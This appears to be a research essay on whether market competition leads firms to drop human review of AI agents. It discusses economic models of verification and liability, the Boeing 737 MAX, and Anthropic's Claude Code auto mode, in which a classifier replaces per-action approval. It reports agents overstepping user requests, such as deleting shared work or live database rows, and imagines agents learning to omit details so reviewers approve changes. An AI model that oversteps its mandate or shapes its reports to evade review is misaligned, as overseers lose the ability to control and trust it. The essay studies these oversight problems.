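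They exclude military AI from their argument and accept that a very large company could cause a catastrophe before its carelessness put it out of business. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also published by the Knight Institute, they add that a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to go through the slow process organizations follow to adopt new technology. They want governments to pay for better defenses and call the US government's record on this underwhelming.

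### What happened in aviation

Aviation companies compete strongly and cannot hide their accidents. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed a range of experts to find out whether competition was pushing the industry to adopt AI recklessly. Hunt found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), the industry took a measured approach that began with non-critical uses.

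Hunt attributes this caution partly to extensive safety regulation. An aircraft maker must convince a regulator that a system is safe before selling it, which is hard for a machine-learning model whose workings are opaque. AI developers also release new versions much faster than aircraft makers do. The lesson may therefore not apply to a company that can update its help-desk agent overnight without outside approval.

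The airline industry is also unusually good at learning from small failures. Anyone who works in US aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and analysts search the reports for signs of future accidents. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes this system and puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. This record reflects a century of accidents, regulation and shared data, as well as airlines' wish to keep their customers.

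Hunt's interviews describe the aviation industry before companies began selling chatbots to the public. Regulators have stayed cautious since. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a plan for introducing AI in small steps, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the industry was still holding AI to its existing safety standards.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even in commercial aviation, competition contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a fuel-efficient jet from Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

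Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. Boeing also removed references to MCAS from pilots' materials. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two planes, and 346 people died in the crashes.

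The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month investigation. They blamed faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures first among the five main factors. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules, and the staff took this as proof that the rules were inadequate.

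MCAS could act without a pilot's approval, so the main protection was the pilots' ability to notice and correct a mistake. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing lowered pilots' chance of catching an error by not telling them about MCAS or training them on it.

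People who think markets reward caution can reply that Boeing paid heavily for cutting corners, and that every other manufacturer could see this. Regulators grounded its best-selling jet, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put the company's losses in the billions of dollars. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA.

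But the prospect of such losses didn't prevent the crashes. Suppose a safer design and full training would have cost $1 billion, and a disaster would cost the company $20 billion. Managers would expect the precautions to save money only if they thought the precautions lowered the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points. Managers who trust their design will put the reduction much lower, however much a disaster would cost. They may also expect to have left before one happens. The MAX's chief engineer and the program's general manager had both left those posts before the first crash.

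The case shows that large penalties can fail, but not how often they succeed. Boeing and Airbus may have rejected many dangerous designs for fear of a crash, but those decisions would not appear in accident records.

### Where the brakes should be strongest

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a vehicle crashes, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. They think this helps explain why the driverless-car company Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its license and fell behind. It is much harder to show that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone, and researchers still disagree about the effects. When TikTok's success pressured other social media companies to rely more on such algorithms, neither the market nor regulators did much to stop them.

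The same reasoning gives different predictions for different failures at the payment company:

| Failure | How often it happens | Who notices | Expected pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a refund to the wrong account | Often | The customer, within days | Strong |
| The agent hands an account to a fraudster | Rarely | The customer, perhaps weeks later | Moderate if the customer can prove the cause, otherwise weak |
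| The agent's replies make customers give up | Often | Customers, but not the managers who count tickets | Weak unless customers leave |

Customers can see even less of how a frontier developer trains and tests its models, so they probably put less pressure on that work than on the products they use. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races to develop models than about races to deploy them, because they think most harm arises when someone puts a system to use.

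If markets reward caution, we should expect companies to give agents new powers gradually, starting where mistakes do little harm, and to keep tight control of high-stakes work even where no law requires it. Widespread use of poorly supervised agents for such work would be evidence against this view. Its proponents describe the lack of data on whether such use is increasing as one of the most critical gaps in knowledge about AI's effects.

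## The view that it depends on who pays for the harm and who can check the work

The payment company drops its $4 check if it pays for 30% of the fraud and keeps it if it pays for 90%. Its rivals, staff and software are the same in both cases. Economists who hold the third view conclude that competition has no fixed effect on safety. Competition pushes a company to cut whatever costs it more than it saves. Whether that includes safety depends on who pays for the harm and how expensive it is to check the agent's work:

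| | The company pays for most of the harm | Others pay for most of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Work is cheap to check | It checks the work | It checks only as much as its own losses justify |
| Work is expensive to check | It limits what the agent may do, or keeps people on the task | It lets the agent work unchecked |

People who expect a race to the bottom mostly describe the situations in the right-hand column, while people who expect markets to reward caution mostly describe those in the left.

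### When a check costs more than a company will spend

Catalini, Hui and Wu model this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They rank all tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). Automating a task costs i/K, where K is the computing power and reusable knowledge available to AI. Companies automate a task when this cost is below the wage, w. If w is 1 and K is 0.5, they automate the easier half of all tasks. If K doubles to 1, they automate everything.

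In the model, verifying a task costs w·t/S. The feedback delay, t, is how long it takes to find out whether the result was good. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment paid off. The cost covers the whole delay, not only the minutes spent reviewing, because the reviewer stays responsible until the outcome is clear. S is the reviewer's experience, which lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome.

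Each company also has a verification budget, B, which is the most it will pay to check a task. A task with a wage of 1, a delay of 2 and experience of 1 costs 2 to verify, so a company with a budget of 1.5 leaves it unchecked. If a new law makes the company pay for more of the harm and its budget rises to 2.5, the company checks the task, even though the software and the competition haven't changed.

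A shorter delay would also work. If the company could learn the outcome in half the time, verification would cost 1, and the company would check the task even with the original budget. At the payment company, a text message to the customer after every account change could reveal a hijacking within hours instead of weeks.

The danger zone in this model contains the tasks that are cheap to automate but cost more to verify than the budget B. This budget plays the same role as φ·q·p·h in the earlier rule for dropping a check, since it reflects what a review is worth to the company. But B can be low either because the harm falls on someone else or because there is hardly any harm to prevent. For example, nobody would pay an expert to verify an agent's choice of greeting in an email, and leaving it unchecked does no harm. A count of tasks in the danger zone would therefore overstate the danger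 unless it separated these two cases.

The core model also assumes that companies automate every task that is cheap to automate, even when no one can check the work. A company that had to pay for every mistake might leave the tasks no one can check to a person.

### Why leaving work unchecked can be profitable

Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting damage as a leak:

(1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L

Here L is the amount of work that agents do, s_v is the share of it that companies can afford to verify, and τ is how closely the agents' work matches what people want, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks, companies verify 600 of them, and τ is 0.9. The leak is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 tasks' worth of work that looks finished but isn't what anyone wanted. If agents then do three times as many tasks while companies still verify only 600, the leak grows sixfold, to 0.1 × 0.8 × 3,000 = 240.

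One of the paper's examples of such work is a program that passes all its tests but contains a hidden security flaw. The formula assumes that verification catches everything. If reviewers caught only half of the faulty work, as they did at the payment company, the leak in the first case would be 70 instead of 40.

A company compares the cost of checking with the share of the damage it has to pay for. In the paper's sketch of this decision, a company spends more on verification when its liability is greater. It also spends more when it runs more agents, because it has more at stake, and less when its agents are better aligned. If it pays for none of the damage, its verification budget falls to the minimum, and unverified deployment becomes the most profitable choice.

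Two further problems reduce checking. The tools and lessons from one company's checks also help rivals that didn't pay for them. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work won't pay extra for checking, so careful suppliers lose business to careless ones.

The same competition could reward safety if failures were expensive for the companies that caused them. Catalini and colleagues expect that companies would then sell guaranteed results. The company that could check its agents' work most cheaply could offer the cheapest guarantee.

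Proponents of this view support the importance of checking by pointing out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits their model, but these were also among the first things that AI did well. Another of their examples fits less well with the idea that the outcome depends on who pays for the harm. The property company Zillow lost heavily in 2021 on a home-buying business whose software had overvalued houses. Zillow owned the houses, so it had a strong incentive to check the prices. Slow feedback can evidently cause a failure even when the company bears the loss.

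A good test would compare companies that use agents for the same task and face the same cost of checking, but pay for different shares of the harm. If the companies that pay for a larger share don't check more, this view is wrong about the importance of liability. The paper doesn't include such a comparison. Its core model takes wages and budgets as given, and the paper leaves the full formal treatment of how companies set their budgets to a later version.

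### Why checking could become more expensive

Computing power makes automation cheaper in this model, but human experience limits how cheap verification can get. People gain experience through practical work and lose it over time. Suppose experience fades at a rate of 0.4 a year and people spend 0.4 of their time on practical work. Experience then settles at 0.4/0.4 = 1. If agents do half of that work instead, experience falls toward 0.5, where verifying the task in the earlier example costs 4 instead of 2. The law raised the budget only to 2.5, so it would no longer make the company check the task.

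Kulveit and colleagues also worried that companies would stop training people for jobs they expected to automate. On this view, losing that training makes checking more expensive for everyone, including companies that want to do it. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost practice with realistic simulations, much as pilots train in flight simulators.

As reviewers gain experience, their wages may also rise faster than their speed. If a reviewer with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times the wage, the cost of verification doubles. And reviewers' corrections become training data for the next generation of agents, which makes automation even cheaper.

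But checking doesn't always depend on scarce experts. Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to do. If better tools lowered the cost of verification as quickly as computing power lowered the cost of automation, the danger zone might not grow. Companies could test this by recording each year what they spend to verify the same kind of task, and whether new reviewers catch as many planted errors as earlier ones did.

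A company can also have one AI system check another, which costs less as computing power becomes cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that this can create false confidence. Suppose the payment company's agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 account changes. A checker that misses a random 10% of the mistakes lets 10 through, but one built on the same model as the agent may accept the same fraudulent requests and let 90 through. The company's records would still show that all 10,000 changes were checked.

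In the model, AI checking multiplies the speed at which agents drift away from what people want. The paper assumes that this multiplier is much larger than 1 but doesn't estimate it. It probably varies a lot between tasks and between pairs of models. A company could plant known errors in an agent's work and compare how many are missed by a person, by an AI checker built on the same model as the agent, and by one built on a different model. If the AI checkers missed no more than the person did, the warning about AI checking wouldn't apply to that task. This is possible because automated checks can sometimes outperform people.

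### Why more rivals can mean more automation

A company can escape part of a loss just by sharing a market with other companies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies companies that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers have less to spend, including on their former industry's products.

Each company saves s on every task it automates, and the industry as a whole loses ℓ in sales. If N equal companies share the industry's sales, the one that automates loses only ℓ/N. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A company keeps automating until the next task would save it nothing, which happens when it has automated a share of its tasks equal to

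(s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the companies chose together to maximize their total profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at

(s − ℓ)/k.

Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so s is 0.7. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay from other jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on this industry's products. The lost sales per task, ℓ, are then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If k is 1, the companies choose as follows:

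| Number of companies | Share of tasks each automates | Share that would maximize their total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

A monopolist makes the best choice for the industry because it suffers the whole loss in sales. With very many companies, each automates twice as much as would be best for them jointly. The lost sales and the cost of automating then cancel out all the savings, so the companies earn no more than if none had automated.

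Companies would automate too much even if they saw this coming, because each one does better by automating no matter what its rivals do. An agreement between some of the companies would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on automation would eliminate it if the tax equaled the loss that each company imposes on its rivals. With seven companies, that tax would be 0.30 per task.

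The harm in this model is lost consumer demand, not accidents. The model has no misbehaving agents and no checks for a company to drop. But its division by N, which means that each company bears a smaller share of the harm as the number of companies grows, also applies to accidents that damage a whole industry's reputation. If one payment company's agent leaked customers' data and people stopped trusting all such companies, the careless company would suffer only part of the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, worries that an AI accident comparable to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage all AI companies in this way.

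But the division by N doesn't apply to harm that a court can assign to one company. If the payment company has to compensate its own customers in full, it pays the same amount whether it has one rival or fifty. *The AI Layoff Trap* therefore gives no general reason to expect more accidents in more competitive markets.

Even for consumer demand, the result depends on what happens to the workers who are replaced. If they moved into better-paid jobs, automation would increase sales, and companies would automate too little because their rivals would get most of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of income. They also assume in their basic model that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Spending by owners and falling wages both reduce excess automation, but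 neither eliminates it under conditions they consider realistic. More productive AI increases it, because each company automates further to try to take customers from the others.

They propose looking for mass layoffs and falling profits at the same time in industries with many competitors, and acknowledge that AI had not yet displaced enough workers for this test. Falling profits would not be conclusive, since companies that all adopt the same technology may cut their prices as their costs fall. Evidence that an industry's own layoffs had reduced spending on its products would be more convincing.

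### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it is liable for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 bill the same as a possible $30,000 bill.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion could take a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.9%:

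| Size of the disaster | Most of the harm the company can pay for | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | 20% | $10 million | $2 million |
| $100 billion | 2% | $100 million | $2 million |

Once the harm exceeds $2 billion, the company has no reason to spend more on preventing it. A $10 million precaution against the $100 billion disaster would be an excellent investment for society, but the company would refuse to make it.

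This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care, so the company could escape liability by taking the $10 million precaution. It would do so to avoid a 1% chance of losing $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million. Shavell found that negligence rules give stronger incentives for this reason. But if proper care cost $30 million, the company would save money by being negligent, even though society would still gain from the precaution. A court also has to be able to work out what proper care would have been, which is difficult if no one can check how an AI system works.

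The comparison between the two rules also depends on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell assumes it takes effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines what follows from that assumption. If care takes money, a company that may go bankrupt gets a discount on it, because after a disaster the money would have gone to the victims anyway. Trout notes that this discount matters little for rare catastrophes. With a 0.9% chance of disaster, it lowers the cost of a $10 million precaution by only about $90,000.

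The law could require companies to buy insurance. Few judgment-proof companies would choose to buy full coverage, since most of the premium would pay for harm that they would never have had to pay for. With compulsory insurance, the company pays for the expected harm through its premiums. But this makes it more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions it takes and charge it accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take any. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reaches a similar conclusion, and warns that financial requirements can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might be able to afford the $100,000 of damage it causes on average, but not have the millions of dollars that a rare accident would cost.

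Very large companies are judgment-proof only for very large disasters. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay for $100 billion of harm, although its value might collapse after the disaster. Small companies can have the same problem with ordinary mistakes, because software repeats an error for every customer. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies with few assets that sell automated legal help to thousands of people, often under contracts that limit their liability. If such a company had $5 million and one error cost each of 10,000 customers $5,000, it could pay for at most 10% of the $50 million in damage.

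Customers might protect themselves by avoiding suppliers that can't pay for the harm they cause. Outsiders who never chose the product can't do that, so Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects liability to matter more for harm to them. Competition for customers can lead companies to take too much care if products are similar and buyers can see which is safest. But competition can also reduce safety research, because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the fixed cost.

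There is better evidence for the judgment-proof problem than for the two models of AI. Trout reports that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence of it, and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Those studies don't show how large the effect is for AI companies. The owners of a promising young company may also be careful because a disaster would destroy everything they hoped to earn from it. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing AI companies that sell similar products but differ in wealth. If the poorer ones took as many precautions against large accidents as the richer ones, limited assets would not be an important cause of carelessness in the industry.

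## The view that removing human approval can make systems safer

If the payment company's employee catches fewer than 40% of the harmful account changes, the $4 review isn't worth its cost to anyone. People who hold the fourth view think that approving an AI agent's actions one by one usually prevents too little harm to justify its cost. A company that replaces these approvals with a better safeguard can work faster and cause less harm.

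Their main example is Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an alternative (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

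At first, users had to turn auto mode on. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and small-team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with data on how well people review an agent's actions.

### Why users stop reading the prompts

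Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to take a single action. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode adds a check for these users.

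Anthropic blames approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after approving many requests. Outside researchers have found signs of it too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The data are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but the respondents were describing their own work.

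In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may reflect fatigue.

Approval prompts are often hard to judge. Most commercial agents show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command that runs a script can look routine without showing what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 problem reports and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to their files.

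Reading everything that agents produce isn't a realistic alternative. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their work week to read it all.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior the researchers were measuring. Approving the command did no damage.

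The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Fatigue can't explain the whole result, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so a developer responsible for a company's customer database might approve far fewer dangerous commands. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that many developers are also inattentive on real projects, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they miss.

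### What a 13.6% catch rate is worth

Suppose the payment company's employee did no better than these testers. If one change in 1,000 were harmful and each harmful change caused $10,000 of damage, a review would prevent an average of 0.136 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $1.36 of damage. The company should then drop the $4 review even if it had to pay for all the fraud.

Applying the classifier's catch rate to the same changes gives:

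| Who checks | Share of harmful changes caught | Damage prevented per change |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 13.6% | $1.36 |
| The classifier | 89.0% | $8.90 |
| Both, if either can block | 89.6% | $8.96 |

Adding human approval to the classifier achieved very little in this test, where testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Catalini and colleagues worried that an AI checker would share the agent's blind spots, but the testers rarely caught what the classifier missed.

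But the $4 pays for a proper review, so it is unfair to count all of it against the testers' result. In a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people spent about eight seconds on each prompt, which costs 13 cents at $60 an hour. If nothing else protects the customer, that quick check is worth having because it prevents $1.36 of damage. Once the classifier is in place, the check prevents only another 6 cents of damage and is no longer worth its cost.

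A company that pays for 30% of the harm would spend up to $2.67 per change on a classifier this good, so it might install one without pressure from a court. But it would also drop a good review without replacing it, so we can tell whether customers are safer only by measuring both the old check and its replacement.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

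These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same overall rate of serious harm. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more skilled or given the agent safer tasks. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

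An earlier test was less favorable to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted, for example by deleting shared work after a vague request to clean up. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%) and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

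A company can improve a classifier for all its users at once, which it can't do with human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier on deliberately harmful actions. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Agents that stop less often may do more, which gives them more chances to cause harm. In the tester study, about 86% of dangerous commands got past people and 11% got past the classifier. If those rates held in practice, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more of them got through than under human approval.

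### What Anthropic and its customers gain

Users at businesses that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Teams that adopt a new feature early may already have been more productive, so auto mode may not have caused all of that increase. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

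Anthropic sells access to these agents, so it gains when they run for longer. It would have had a commercial reason to remove the prompts even if people had been good at answering them. This is a good reason to want someone else to repeat its results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation of the security results. He agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, a limit that works whether or not anyone catches a bad action.

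The new default also affects people who did read the prompts. If they had never chosen a setting, their new sessions start in auto mode unless they switch back. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some customers do this already. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and one at the robotics company Nuro who reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. If the fourth view is right, a careful company should work this way, requiring fewer approvals overall and checking the most important actions more closely. But Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most.

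Users who approve fewer actions may still supervise an agent in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage records, in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Did the products wear the reviewers down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people review agents badly but blame the way companies design and use the products. Developers measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and leave most of the oversight to users. Users then have to judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own goal and following a fast stream of technical detail. If they are right, the 13.6% catch rate results partly from commercial choices, and a company that uses it to justify removing people is citing a problem its industry helped create.

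Mitchell and colleagues, like Catalini and colleagues, expect people who rely on AI to lose the skills they need to supervise it. Bad oversight could then make the agents worse. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approval is a proxy for well-checked work, so this would be another case of Goodhart's law. At the payment company, an agent rewarded for approved changes could learn to leave out details that would make the employee ask questions. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible failure but don't show that it has happened.

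In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an earlier version of the problem in industrial plants. She observed that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and can make the rest harder. The operator still has to watch for rare faults and take over in an emergency, but no longer gets the daily practice needed to do so. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect the faults instead.

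This supports Anthropic's decision, since the classifier works like such an alarm. But Bainbridge also asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. A user who hasn't examined a command for months is unlikely to notice. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators, because their operators rarely have to step in. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that automate to spend less on this training.

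Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. They evidently pay more attention to plans, although they may reject many of them for being unhelpful rather than dangerous.

Even experts can defer to an agent on larger decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 50 experienced analysts worked with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, participants chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable,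 but a person's approval of a plan may add less independent judgment than the person believes.

### Could a better checkpoint catch more?

Mitchell and colleagues want companies to redesign oversight instead of giving up on it. An agent could finish a unit of work and present all the changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate. Reviewers could record their own opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could require breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for output alone. The person who approves an action should not benefit from approving it.

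In the tester study, people caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so breaks alone would probably not turn a prompt of that kind into a good check.

Another proposal is to plant known errors, called canaries, in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. This would measure the catch rate and also give reviewers something to find. Bainbridge warned against a related idea, artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. An employer might avoid this by telling reviewers that some errors are deliberate. Testing the classifier the same way would partly answer the question of who notices when the alarm fails.

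The payment company could also use a classifier to choose what the employee reviews. Suppose it blocks 89% of harmful changes and 0.4% of harmless ones, and sends everything it blocks to the employee. Out of a million changes, the employee would review about 890 harmful ones and 4,000 harmless ones, at a cost of about $20,000 instead of $4 million. Nearly one in five reviewed changes would be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 before, so the employee would have much more reason to pay attention.

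The employee could still approve the wrong ones, as Yan's simulation shows. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through an imaginary day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of controlling it:

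| How the person controlled the assistant | Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 59.6% |
| Decided only the actions that a model referred to them | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | About 40% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and people approved nearly half of them, which is an argument for letting a classifier's block stand. Writing rules in advance didn't help, because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

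People who had to approve each action did far better here than Anthropic's testers, perhaps partly because the prompts were easier to understand. But the actions were also much milder, and some participants may have been happy to have a lounge pass. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants didn't have to stay alert for a single rare danger. We therefore can't tell from the two catch rates how much it would help to make prompts clearer.

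A fairer test would compare human reviewers with a classifier on the same dangerous commands and at the same cost. The reviewers would work in a well-designed process with clear consequences, planted errors and time to think. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues report such a test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI. A company that added these safeguards could lose customers to one that removed them, even if its reviewers caught more dangerous commands.

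## Are firms removing human checks from AI agents, and what do they gain?

Auto mode is one developer's answer to inattentive reviewers. More broadly, usage records show people reviewing a smaller share of what agents do, at least in software. Surveys of managers give conflicting results on whether companies are giving up human checks, partly because they cover different checks. The gains are easier to see, with companies getting a lot more code and somewhat more finished software.

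### How much people let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, just before auto mode came out. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The two groups may be different kinds of people, since someone who dislikes working this way may quit long before the 750th session.

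Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

An interruption comes later than an approval, after the agent has started to act. If the payment company's employee only watched the agent, they might not stop it until the third wrong refund. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. Users made 17% of them because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% because they already had the help they needed.

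The longest turns grew quickly between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as new users joined. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so this growth concerns a tiny fraction of the work.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest runs grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while people stepped in 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas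 even the longest runs in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes.

That last comparison is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the five hours are how long a person would need and the 42 minutes are how long the agent worked. METR's estimate also refers to tasks that the model completes half the time, and a company that loses money on every failure has good reason not to leave an agent alone with such tasks. Some of the overhang may therefore be ordinary caution about reliability.

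Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement appeared to fall from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls without information on whether someone at the customer's company reviewed the work later.

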